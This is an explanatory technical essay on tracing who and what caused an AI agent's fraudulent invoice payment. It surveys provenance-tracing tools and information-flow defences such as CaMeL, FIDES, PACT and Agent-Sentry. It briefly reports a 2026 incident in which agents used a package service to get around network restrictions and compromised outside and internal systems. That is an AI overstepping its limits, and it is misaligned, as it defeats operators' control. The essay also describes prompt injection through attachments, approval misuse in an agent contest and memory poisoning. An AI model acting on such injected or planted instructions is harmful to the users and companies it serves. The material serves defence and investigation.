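### Where the chain of authority fails

The most common failure happens without an attack, when employees share their own passwords and keys with agents because it is the quickest way to get the agents working. NIST describes this practice as widespread. The chain then lists only the employee, even for actions the employee knew nothing about. Agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account cause the same problem.

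API keys, fixed codes that let a program use a service, do not identify the caller either, since anyone who obtains the key can use it. Bearer tokens also work for whoever holds them. Even an actor claim that correctly names the payment gateway shows only whom the server meant to authorise. If the token is a bearer token, someone else could have presented it.

These are failures of practice more than of theory, and remedies exist. Companies can issue each agent its own short-lived credentials and require proof of possession, which means the sender must show that it holds a secret key tied to the token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Consumer agents are harder because a bank has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is at an early stage of work on agent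 credentials bound to a user's identity.

An agent that serves several users can act on the wrong user's authority. In the system Lampson and colleagues designed, a program that speaks for more than one principal includes a number in each message to identify the authority behind it. The operating system confirms which program sent the message, but the program chooses the number. If a shared invoice agent works for two employees and only one may change supplier records, the agent could use that employee's authority to make a change for the other's invoice. The log would then show an employee who had the right permission but nothing to do with the invoice. Companies can prevent this by running a separate instance for each user, or by having the harness choose the token instead of the model.

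The employee authorises the task when typing the instruction, but the agent decides on most of the actions later. Token exchange happens once, and cancelling the employee's token does not automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. A derived token that lasts an hour might therefore still permit payments after the employee has withdrawn the instruction.

Lampson and colleagues limited this risk by making delegations expire after about 30 minutes unless they were renewed all the way up the chain, so a withdrawal would take effect within roughly that time. For jobs that continue after the user logs out, they suggested having a separate, highly available program renew the credentials, but they had not worked out the details. An invoice agent that runs overnight has the same problem.

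Giving an authorisation a short lifetime doesn't help if the task changes direction before it expires. Tallam proposes that the policy software should take earlier steps into account, so that an agent that has read confidential material can't then send data outside the company in the same session. A similar rule could stop an agent from changing bank details after it has read an outside attachment. It would also block some legitimate changes, because suppliers often send new bank details in attachments.

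A company can also ask a person to approve each sensitive step, but how well this works depends on how well the service checks what the approval covers. In *When Approval Becomes Execution*, Shi and Mou (2026) examined what happens when that check is too weak. They competed in a security contest built around OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, in a simulated office with a document store and an approval service. The aim was to make the agent read or export protected documents through ordinary tool calls, without tampering with the model, the services or the records. Their attack succeeded on all three document targets in the official runs.

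Shi and Mou then did 23 more runs to see how repeatable the result was. In all nine runs of the original setup, the agent obtained and used an approval. It completed the exact target action in eight of them and chose a different document operation in the other. They also tested four variants, each with one element removed, such as the businesslike wording of the task, and all 12 of these runs succeeded. Two tests that did not involve documents failed.

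The weakness lay in how loosely the approval was tied to the action. Shi and Mou argue that an approval should be valid only for one particular combination, which they write as

C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)

where u is the requester, p the approver, r the resource, a the action, d the recipient and q the purpose. In their runs, the approval was just another argument in a tool call. The document service accepted it, and the traces show no check that all six elements matched the request.

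The variants suggest that the service was responsible rather than any particular wording, but three runs of each variant are too few to show that the removed elements made no difference. With three successes in three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. All the successful runs also came from one simulated office, and Shi and Mou limit their conclusions to that setting. The study is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens in real companies.

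A log can therefore contain an approval for every action and still be misleading about who authorised it. An auditor would see an approval for each successful document request, but could not tell whether the named approver had any authority over that document. Shi and Mou recommend that services bind approvals to the full combination and check it again when the action takes place. This should block a mismatched approval, but they did not test any defences.

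In the invoice run, even an approval tied to the right supplier might be too loose. Approval to "change the bank details of this supplier" would allow any account number. An approval tied to the specific number would require someone to look at that number, and perhaps to phone the supplier. But NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. The record would then show that someone approved a number they had never checked.

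### What the chain shows about the invoice

Suppose the company had avoided all these failures, so that each program had its own identity, each token required proof of possession, and the employee had the right to change supplier records and had delegated that right to the agent. The investigator could then verify the signatures and trace the payment from the gateway back through the payment agent and the invoice agent to the employee. The chain for step 5 would also lead to the employee, and the token would have allowed the change.

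These findings establish who authorised the run and rule out a stolen password, an outsider who submitted the payment directly, and an agent that exceeded its permissions. They do not show why the account number was wrong. A forged invoice, a hidden instruction or a misreading by the extraction service would each leave the same valid chain as a payment to the right account.

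## Trace the outcome backward through system records

The chain of authority leads back to the employee no matter what was wrong with the invoice. An investigator has to follow the data instead of the permissions to learn where the false account number came from. Security teams have long done this after break-ins. They start from the damage, such as a replaced file, and work back through the operating system's records to where the attacker got in.

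This method is called backward tracing. *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024), a survey of investigation tools, describes BackTracker (2003) as perhaps the earliest tool to automate it.

### How BackTracker works

A running program, or process, must call the operating system to read a file, start another process or receive data from the network. BackTracker logs these calls and treats each one as a possible dependency. A process that reads a file may depend on that file, a file may depend on any process that writes to it, and a new process depends on the one that started it.

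The investigator chooses a file or process known to be wrong, called the detection point, and the time by which it was wrong. BackTracker then reads the log from the latest event to the earliest and builds a provenance graph. It adds an event only if that event could have affected something already in the graph early enough to contribute to the problem.

In an example from BackTracker's developers, file X has the wrong contents at time 10. The log contains nine events:

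| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Process A starts process B |
| 1 | B writes file 1 |
| 2 | B writes file 2 |
| 3 | A reads file 0 |
| 4 | A starts process C |
| 5 | C reads file 1 |
| 6 | C writes file X |
| 7 | C reads file 2 |
| 8 | A starts process D |

The tool works through them as follows:

1. It skips the events at times 8 and 7, because neither affects file X, the only item in the graph so far.
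2. At time 6 it finds that C wrote file X. It adds C with a time limit of 6, since nothing that reached C later can have affected what C wrote.
3. At times 5 and 4 it adds file 1, which C read, and process A, which started C.
4. At time 3 it adds file 0, which A read. It skips time 2, because file 2 is not in the graph.
5. At times 1 and 0 it adds B, which wrote file 1, and the link from A to B.

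Six of the nine events remain. Process C read file 2 only after writing file X, so file 2 can't be the cause.

A link in the graph means only that one thing could have affected another, so a path to the outcome does not prove a cause. If the log is complete, though, investigators can rule out anything that has no path to the outcome. They can also follow the same records forward from a known cause to find everything it may have damaged. In the invoice run, tracing forward from the changed ledger entry would lead to next month's payment to the same supplier.

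### Tests on real break-ins

The developers set up honeypots, computers left exposed so that attackers will break into them. They analysed three real attacks and one they carried out themselves on a machine deliberately kept busy.

| Attack | Events in the log | Events in the graph | Events after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the login program | 1,204,166 | 9,825 | 28 |
| Tried to gain administrator rights (same log) | 1,204,166 | 2,635 | 25 |
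| Scanned other computers | 382,955 | 2,414 | 41 |
| Developers' own attack | 55,894,869 | 3,387 | 81 |

Tracing alone removed more than 99% of the events but left thousands, still too many for a person to read. Filters then reduced them to a readable number. One filter ignores a few files that almost every session touches, such as the file that records typed commands. Each session reads this file when it starts and adds to it when it ends, which created real but unhelpful links between the attacker's session and the developers' own logins. The developers warn that ignoring a file can hide a vital step. Other filters are safer, such as one that hides files no process changed during the period under investigation.

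Logging slowed the busy machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day. Building the graph took less than 20 seconds for each real attack and almost three hours for the simulated one. In all three real attacks the intruder came in through the web server, so the tests cover a narrow range of break-ins.

The first attack also shows that a correct graph may do little to settle who is to blame. The intruder downloaded a malicious program and left it on the machine. Later, a developer noticed the file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced the login program. The graph includes both the intruder's download and the developer's session, and the login program would not have been replaced without both.

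### Dependence explosion

BackTracker treats each process as a single item, however long it runs. This works for a program that does one job and exits, but a browser or mail program may run all day and handle hundreds of unrelated jobs. The graph then connects every output to every earlier input. An item with m inputs and n outputs can have up to m × n possible flows through it, according to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

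Suppose a process reads 200 inputs and then writes 50 outputs. Any input could have affected any output, so there are 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links. If the process was doing 50 separate jobs, each with 4 inputs and 1 output, an investigator who could tell the jobs apart would have only 50 × 4 = 200 links to consider. For a single suspicious output, the number of candidate inputs would fall from 200 to 4.

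The order of events helps much less. If the process finished each job before starting the next, the first output could depend on 4 inputs, the second on 8, and so on up to all 200 for the last, which still leaves 5,100 possible links.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) reports a realistic staged attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails. The user clicked a malicious link in one of the emails, and the browser downloaded a program that gave outsiders access to the computer. Tracing backward from that program led to the browser but couldn't narrow the source further, because any of the browser's 225 network connections could have been responsible. Picking the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because the browser saves files with a delay and had handled 21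 harmless connections between showing the malicious page and writing the file.

Shao, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *PROGQL* that provenance graphs still often exceed a million links and that existing tools often need more than 100 gigabytes of memory to analyse them. Their query system uses far less memory, but its design assumes that analysts will add their own knowledge about which links to follow.

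### Splitting a process into jobs

BEEP, the remedy Lee and colleagues propose, divides a process into smaller units. Most long-running programs are built around a loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, and BEEP treats each pass as one unit. All 94 long-running programs the researchers examined, from web servers to text editors, had such a loop.

BEEP finds the loops by analyzing training runs of the program, so it does not need the source code. It also finds the places in memory where one unit stores work for another. For instance, a browser may load a page in one unit and queue a download for another unit to save. BEEP then modifies the program to log the start of each unit and these transfers. Without a record of the transfers, an investigator could not connect the saved file to the page.

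In the email case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 links to 23 and identified the right message. In another staged attack, the intruder edited the command history to hide the break-in. Every later session read that file, so ordinary forward tracing marked 348 processes and 512 files as possibly affected, while BEEP marked 4 processes and 1 file. Ignoring the history file would have hidden part of the damage.

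Lee and colleagues report graphs that were 40.93 times smaller on average over three staged attacks. They calculated that figure from the combined totals, and the reductions in individual cases range from about 7 to 172 times. Their test on 100 randomly chosen files from one person's day of computer use better reflects ordinary conditions. There the graphs were about 13.5 times smaller, and the added logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

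BEEP assumes that one pass through the loop corresponds to one meaningful job and that the training runs exercise every important transfer. Ma, Zhai and colleagues showed in *MPI* (2017) that both assumptions can fail. When they applied loop-based splitting to five minutes of browsing, the graph had thousands of items, because scrolling a page or moving the mouse created new units. The chain also broke at one page because nobody had used the "Go back" button during training.

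In MPI, programmers mark the parts of the code that represent a job, such as the data structure for a browser tab. Software then inserts logging wherever the program switches between jobs. An investigator can look at the same browsing session by tab, website or page, and most programs needed only two or three marks for each way of dividing them. Someone must have the source code and know which structures matter. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues) later automated the search for what to mark.

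Units can also come from the login system. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) deals with attackers who move between a company's computers. It follows individual logon sessions, because linking two machines every time they communicate would add many false links. An investigator can then connect what a user did on one machine to the session it started on the next, and leave out everyone else's activity.

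### Ranking events by rarity

NoDoze, from 2019, ranks the paths through the graph without changing the units. As Li and colleagues describe it, the tool scores each link by how often similar events have happened before, passes the scores along the paths and sets aside paths made up of common events. The assumption is that an attack always involves something unusual.

That might work for the invoice if the agent rarely changes bank details. If it updates several suppliers' records every week, step 5 would look routine. Rarity helps even less with accidental errors, because the call looks the same in the log whether the extraction service reads a number correctly or misreads it.

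Li and colleagues warn that ranking and similar methods only reduce dependence explosion, and that attackers can break the assumptions behind them. They also say that splitting processes into units relies on assumptions about those units that do not always hold. Following data inside each program would be more accurate, but they report that it makes programs run two to ten times slower or worse. The next section covers the equivalent for agents, which is tracking the source of each tool argument. All these methods also need a complete log, and Rao notes that investigation tools tend to be designed as if they had one.

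### An agent's context as a long-running process

In an agent run, the model's context corresponds to the long-running process. Its inputs are instructions and tool results, and its outputs are the tool calls the model requests.

Suppose the investigator of the 48,000 euro payment takes the changed ledger entry as the detection point. The ledger's log shows that the agent wrote the entry at step 5, so the currency conversion at step 6 can't have affected it. Up to this point, backward tracing works as it does for a file. But the trace then reaches the model's context, and everything in it at step 5 is a possible cause of the change. The investigator is stuck, like the one who traced a malicious program to a browser with 225 connections.

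Applied to an agent, the classical remedy is to give each sub-task its own context. Suppose an agent collects four tool results for each of twelve invoices and then makes twelve payments. In a single context, any of the 48 results could have influenced any of the 12 payments, which gives 48 × 12 = 576 possible links. If the harness starts a new context for each invoice, each payment can be linked only to its own four results, which leaves 12 × 4 = 48. The operator's rules and the employee's instruction are present in every context, so they remain possible causes of every payment in both cases.

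The closest precedent is *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018), which relied on browsers and mail programs already designed to keep each website or email in a separate compartment. It used the system calls that accompany a switch between compartments to assign each event to the right one, without modifying the program. ProPatrol identified the responsible compartment in all five attacks tested and slowed the system by less than 2%. However, a company had to restrict its employees to programs built this way. A company that wants traceable agents faces a similar choice when it selects a harness.

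Transfers between separate contexts need the same care as transfers between BEEP's units, so the harness has to log any summary or instruction that one context passes to another. Contexts may also be connected through outside records. In the invoice run, the ledger resembles the command history file in BackTracker's tests, because every job reads it and many jobs write to it. BackTracker's developers could leave the history file out of the graph and still explain the attacks they tested, but leaving out the ledger would remove the record that carried the false account number into the payment.

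### Where the comparison breaks down

BEEP divides a program's execution into units based on the program's code. When a mail program displays a message, it runs instructions that fetch that message. If it also uses data from another message, it does so at a particular point in the code, where BEEP can log the use.

A model's context does not separate jobs in this way. The text of the third invoice is still available when the model works on the seventh. A heading that reads "invoice 7" may encourage the model to focus on that invoice, but an instruction hidden in the third can still have an effect.

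The harness is an ordinary program, so a tool like BEEP could presumably find its loop. But the model's context contains the results of earlier passes, so each new unit would depend on all the previous ones. Those links can't be dismissed as false, because any of the earlier text may have influenced the model.

An investigator therefore can't work out the divisions between an agent's jobs afterwards by studying code or watching training runs. Someone has to separate the jobs before the run by limiting the text in each context. This may make the agent perform worse. An agent that sees one invoice at a time can't notice that invoices from two suppliers give the same bank account, which might have exposed a forgery. And if one context contains an invoice, an extraction result and a ledger entry, separating the jobs doesn't show which of the three led to the change.

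### Language models as investigators

Language models can also do the tracing. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that investigates break-ins by querying small parts of the provenance graph instead of following every link. One agent proposes what to look for next, such as the process that contacted a certain address. Another turns the request into a database query and first counts the results. If there are more than 50, it sends the request back to be narrowed.

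MINOS then assesses each event the query finds. One instance of the model generates arguments that the event is part of an attack, another generates arguments that it is benign, and a third classifies the event. A memory agent keeps a summary of the confirmed events and the stages of the attack so far, so the other agents don't need the full history in context.

Wang and colleagues tested MINOS on 14 attack scenarios from public datasets in which the attack events are known. Recall is the share of those events that a method finds, and precision is the share of the events it returns that belong to the attack.

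| Method | Recall | Precision | Average number of events returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINOS | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |
| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
| Single agent with the same tools | 0.40 | 0.15 | 120 |

The true attacks had 24 events on average. A list of 35 events that contains nearly all of them is short enough for a person to check in one sitting. MINOS took about 21 minutes per scenario, while NoDoze took only seconds.

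The single agent failed partly because it had only one context. On one large dataset, the context filled up and the agent stopped early. Elsewhere, it misjudged an early event and followed the wrong branch. MINOS also adds arguments for and against each event, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate contexts. When Wang and colleagues removed those arguments, precision fell to 0.51 and recall to 0.89, still far above the single agent's scores.

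Precision dropped from 0.64 to 0.33 when a smaller model replaced GPT-5.2 in every role except writing queries, so stronger models may improve on these results. However, the scores count every event equally, so a graph can miss the entry point and still have high recall. In one scenario, MINOS found only three quarters of the events because it misidentified the stage of the attack it had reached and stopped too soon.

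MINOS uses a database of known attack techniques to select events that look like part of an attack. This works better for tracing a forged invoice or a hidden instruction than an accidental error. If the extraction service misread a genuine invoice, no event in the run was malicious, and an investigator would need a system that traces where the number came from.

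## Track where each tool argument came from

The agent's software can record the source of each value during the run, so investigators don't have to reconstruct it afterwards. If the record shows that the account number in step 5 came from the extraction service, which read it from an email attachment, an investigator can go straight to the attachment. The software can also use this record before a tool call runs, for example to block a ledger entry that contains a number from an attachment.

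### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for placing such checks outside the model. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program that may be hostile. The model can request any action, but a reference monitor blocks whatever the policy forbids, whether the request results from an attack, a model error or a misaligned objective.

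Permissions control only whether the agent can reach data. The position paper therefore adds information-flow control, which tracks data after the agent has read it and restricts where it may go. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure of information flow in every one. However, this analysis is retrospective, and the paper does not rerun the attacks against the defences it recommends.

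Other researchers try to make the models themselves resist manipulation. This usually takes less engineering and blocks less legitimate work, and the position paper accepts that it can substantially reduce successful attacks. Some recent measurements are encouraging. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, found that attacks on agents running Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 succeeded less than 5% of the time in two of seven test settings, so they needed a second model to collect enough successful attacks to study. They also tested a defence that relied only on a language model to review each proposed action. With a carefully tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs.

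With a simpler prompt, the same model blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs. These tests also reused a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adapt. The position paper cites several studies in which adaptive attackers kept succeeding with little extra effort. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

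Controls outside the model have failed too. The position paper discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off, used a shared software-package service to get around network restrictions. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper argues that the principle was sound but the implementation was incomplete, because the package service could make outside requests for the agents and nothing checked those requests.

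A company can use both approaches, and the position paper supports combining them. A monitor that checks the source of an argument is more useful for attribution, because it has to identify that source and can log it. A resistant model prevents some losses but leaves no evidence about the ones that still occur.

### Labels that follow the data

The theory goes back to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels form a lattice, which is an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. In its simplest form there are two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with U above T. The label of a result is the join of the labels of everything that went into it:

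label(result) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

Combining trusted data (T) with untrusted data (U) gives an untrusted result, written T ⊔ U = U. For example, a payment order is untrusted if it combines a trusted supplier number with an untrusted account number.

Labels can hold more detail, such as the set of people who may have written the data. The join is then the union of the sets. If A and B could edit one text and B and C could edit another, a text built from both has the label {A, B, C}, which an investigator can use as a list of suspects. Secrecy labels list who may read the data, and their join is the intersection.

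Nobody can tell from the record which parts of the context a model used, so the simplest safe design gives the whole context one label and applies it to every call the model requests. A policy then blocks any consequential call, such as a payment, that comes from an untrusted context.

In the invoice run, the employee's instruction is trusted. The mailbox search at step 1 may bring in subject lines that outsiders wrote, and opening the invoice at step 2 certainly brings in outside text. Every call after that is untrusted. The policy would stop the theft, but also the payment of every genuine invoice. The labels would be of little use to an investigator either, because the ledger lookup, the overwrite and the payment would all have the same label. The position paper calls this label explosion, which is another form of the dependence explosion in ordinary computer logs.

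Tracking individual values avoids this. The harness keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context and labels each value instead.

### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from outside text but has no access to tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. This description comes from *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds temporal-logic checks on the order of events.

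For the invoice task, the plan might look like this:

```python
for message in search_mail("supplier invoices this week"):
    document = open_attachment(message)
    invoice = quarantined_model("supplier, amount", document)
    account = ledger_account(invoice.supplier)
    pay(account, invoice.amount)
```

The privileged model writes the whole plan before anyone opens an invoice. A hidden instruction in the attachment can change the supplier or the amount, but it can't add a line to the plan. No line in the plan changes a supplier's record, so step 5 could not happen.

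If the employee had also asked the agent to update bank details, the plan would pass an account number from the invoice to the ledger. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call. The function could therefore refuse any new account number that came from an attachment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents and information flow, gives a similar example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address stays untrusted wherever the program passes it.

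The drawback is that the agent can't easily change its plan in response to what it reads. When Sequeira and Iqbal ran CaMeL on two sets of test tasks, it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. It took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 4 to 5 seconds for their own system. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one would probably do better. But they also cite a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL completed none, and even a better model couldn't base its plan on text it isn't allowed to see.

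*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies further gaps, including side channels (such as the time a step takes) and the assumption that the first prompt is trustworthy. If the employee pastes part of a supplier's email into the instruction, the privileged model treats the supplier's words as the employee's own.

### FIDES hides untrusted values

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns a field that is less trusted than the context, the harness stores it in memory and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#open_attachment_0.text#`. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the content when it makes the call. The context stays trusted because the model never sees the text.

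If the model needs something from the hidden text, it can query an isolated second model, whose answer goes into another hidden variable with the same untrusted label. The model can also reveal a variable, but this makes the context untrusted and limits what the agent can do next. As a compromise, FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer because the untrusted text has contributed only one bit.

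Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and other settings. The benchmark also includes 36 attacks that try to make the agent do something else. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack.

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
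| One label for the whole context | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with a single context label completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded with either kind of label and its policies, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

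The model's ability greatly affects how many tasks the agent can still finish. FIDES finished 16 percentage points more tasks than the single-label design with OpenAI's o1, but only 8 points more with GPT-4o, a weaker model. Both models are now old. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from confusion over variable names or unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level.

Other failures were intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES is designed to block transactions that depend on such a file. Tasks like the invoice run are similar, so a finance department would see a higher failure rate than the average.

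The perfect security score came from tests in which Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A company couldn't label fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. They also say that the policies in these tests did not check tool arguments. The policies stopped untrusted text from influencing which call the model made, but a forged account number could still have reached a payment inside a hidden variable. FIDES can check arguments too, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 follow-up by several members of the FIDES team makes the planner aware of the labels, so it asks people for fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks.

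### Different rules for different arguments

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) build a system around this distinction between arguments. A user might ask an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page should determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Their monitor, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles and sets a minimum level of trust for each. The roles include target (a destination such as a recipient or bank account), command, credential and content.

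The levels run from built-in constants through the user's words and tool outputs down to external text. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

Here O is the set of sources and τ is the trust level. The result keeps every source and takes the lower trust level, as in Denning's scheme. (The full record also lists any checks still outstanding.) In the invoice run, the company could let the invoice supply the amount and the payment reference but not the account, which is a target. PACT would then block step 5.

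CaMeL's policies receive the source of every argument, and FIDES can set separate rules for a recipient and a message. Fan and colleagues say that CaMeL and FIDES, unlike PACT, judge each call as a whole, which understates both designs. PACT adds a standard set of roles that software can assign automatically.

When the researchers supplied the correct sources and roles by hand, PACT blocked every attack in their diagnostic tests and completed every legitimate task. In full AgentDojo runs, where software had to infer the sources and roles, PACT stopped all attacks with the three strongest models but completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. On 20 real tools, the software assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct source 77.4% of the time.

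An error rate of that size affects blocking and attribution differently. When a source is unclear, PACT assigns the less trusted label, which may stop a harmless payment but doesn't let an attack through. In an investigation, the same wrong label creates a false lead. All these systems err toward listing too many sources rather than too few, so their labels are better for ruling sources out than for identifying the one responsible.

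Even a correct label doesn't establish what went wrong. The account number would have the same two sources, the attachment and the extraction service, whether the invoice was forged, the service misread a genuine invoice, or the change of bank was real. To tell a misreading from the other two, the investigator has to compare the number printed in the attachment with the number in the service's reply, so the log has to keep the values as well as their labels.

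### Agent-Sentry's provenance graph

Sequeira and Iqbal propose Agent-Sentry, a system that learns what normal runs look like instead of relying on hand-written policies. For each argument of each tool call, Agent-Sentry records its name, its value, the earlier calls or user prompt it came from, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The prompt and the tool calls become the nodes of a provenance graph, and each edge leads from a source to the call that used it.

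Before an action runs, a classifier examines its place in the graph and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, the system checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs. A language model judges whatever remains.

On the researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, the version with a trained classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, and only 3.1% of actions went to the judge. On the original tasks of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, the same classifier blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. One reason is that users in those tasks tend to leave the sensitive details to a file, as in "read this and pay the bill".

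The main figures in the paper's abstract are 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. They come from a version with fixed rules that the researchers fitted to the same runs they tested it on. The researchers argue that this is a fair comparison with systems whose policies already describe the whole benchmark. On runs not used to fit the rules, the figures were 93.2% and 87.1%. These are a better guide to performance in a new deployment, and 87.1% is still well above the 31.0% of tasks that CaMeL completed.

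Agent-Sentry departs from the untrusted-model position by relying on the model to report where each argument came from. The harness adds fields for this to the tool descriptions and removes them before the call runs. A manipulated model could name the wrong source. The system reduces this risk by searching earlier untrusted results for the same text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that some dependence on the model remains. CaMeL and FIDES instead use ordinary software to maintain the labels.

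### Counting untrusted hops

One feature in the graph is the untrusted hop depth, which measures how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For an argument with a set of sources s, the definition amounts to:

```text
depth(s) = the largest value, over every source c in s, of
    0                                          if c is not an untrusted retrieval
    1 + the largest depth of c's own arguments if c is an untrusted retrieval
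```

An argument with no source has depth 0. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as a sign of a laundered injection, one that has passed through several untrusted tools before reaching an action.

Suppose the company classes the mailbox search, the attachment and the extraction service as untrusted, and the ledger as trusted. The invoice run then gives:

| Step | Argument | Source | Depth |
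|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search terms | Employee's instruction | 0 |
| 2 | Message number | Mailbox search (step 1) | 1 |
| 3 | Document | Attachment (step 2) | 2 |
| 5 | New account number | Extraction service (step 3) | 3 |
| 7 | Supplier number | Ledger (step 4) | 0 |
| 8 | Account number | Ledger (step 7) | 0 |

The account number passed through only two untrusted sources. The search adds a third hop because the agent used its result to find the message. If the company classed the search as trusted, the depth at step 5 would be 2.

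At step 8 the depth drops to 0, although the agent is still paying the same false number. The calculation stops at the first trusted tool and doesn't trace how the number got into the ledger. By this measure, the payment to the stranger looks as safe as one to an account the company has used for years.

Other parts of Agent-Sentry could still detect a problem. One feature counts arguments whose text appears word for word in an earlier untrusted result, regardless of the source the model reports. At step 8, it would count the account number, which appears in the extraction service's reply. But a legitimate payment would usually match too, because genuine invoices include the supplier's real account number. The trained classifier also counts earlier actions in the run, so the overwrite at step 5 might make it more likely to flag the payment.

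The rule-based version does worse here. Its test for laundered values flags a number that is missing from the trusted source the model cites, but this number is in the ledger. Another rule even treats the payment as confirmed, since the value comes from a trusted source and appears there. If the classifier did mark the payment as ambiguous, the case would go to the judge because the stranger's account isn't on the list of known values. Sequeira and Iqbal say the judge won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

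The best chance to catch the fraud is therefore at step 5, where the depth is 3 and the new number clearly comes from outside. Even there, a depth of 3 may not look unusual, because an invoice agent gets the amount of every legitimate payment through the same three tools.

### When stored data loses its history

When the agent pays the same supplier next month, the graph contains even less. The depth is 0, and the search for matching outside text finds nothing, because the new invoice shows the genuine account number and the forged one is in last month's run. As a result, the fraudulent payment looks less suspicious than an honest one. If the company added the first payment to its record of legitimate runs before discovering the fraud, the stranger's account would also be on the list of known values.

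*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Someone who examined only one of those conversations would have found the instructions in the app's memory, but no sign of the document or website they came from.

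The formal model behind FIDES remedies this by giving each item a tool writes to storage the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and anything the tool read. A later read returns that label with the value. The overwrite at step 5 would therefore mark the ledger entry as untrusted, step 7 would return an untrusted account number, and a policy that checks arguments could stop step 8.

In their AgentDojo tests, though, Costa and colleagues assigned labels as the tools read the data, using small programs wrapped around each tool. A wrapper that labels everything in the ledger as trusted would lose the data's history, just as Agent-Sentry does. To keep that history, the ledger must store a label for each field, and every program that writes to the ledger must fill it in, including programs unrelated to agents.

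In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a graph that represents persistent memory as nodes, each with its own source and integrity records. They judge that ordinary logs and traces only partly show whether a risk persists after a task ends. They used the graph to reconstruct the path of staged attacks on the agent system OpenClaw, including one that poisoned the agent's memory in one session and exploited it in another. The graph covers what the agent platform stores, so a company would still have to connect its own ledger to it.

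If labels were permanent, a strict system would block nearly every payment, because almost every account number in a ledger originally came from a supplier's letter, form or email and would be marked as untrusted. Someone therefore has to be able to approve a value for a defined purpose, which security researchers call endorsement. PACT does this with a certificate that applies only to particular roles and leaves the original sources in the record. After the employee had phoned the supplier, the account number could have a certificate for payments and still list the attachment it came from. An investigator could then see both where the number came from and who approved it.

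### Influence on the model's choice

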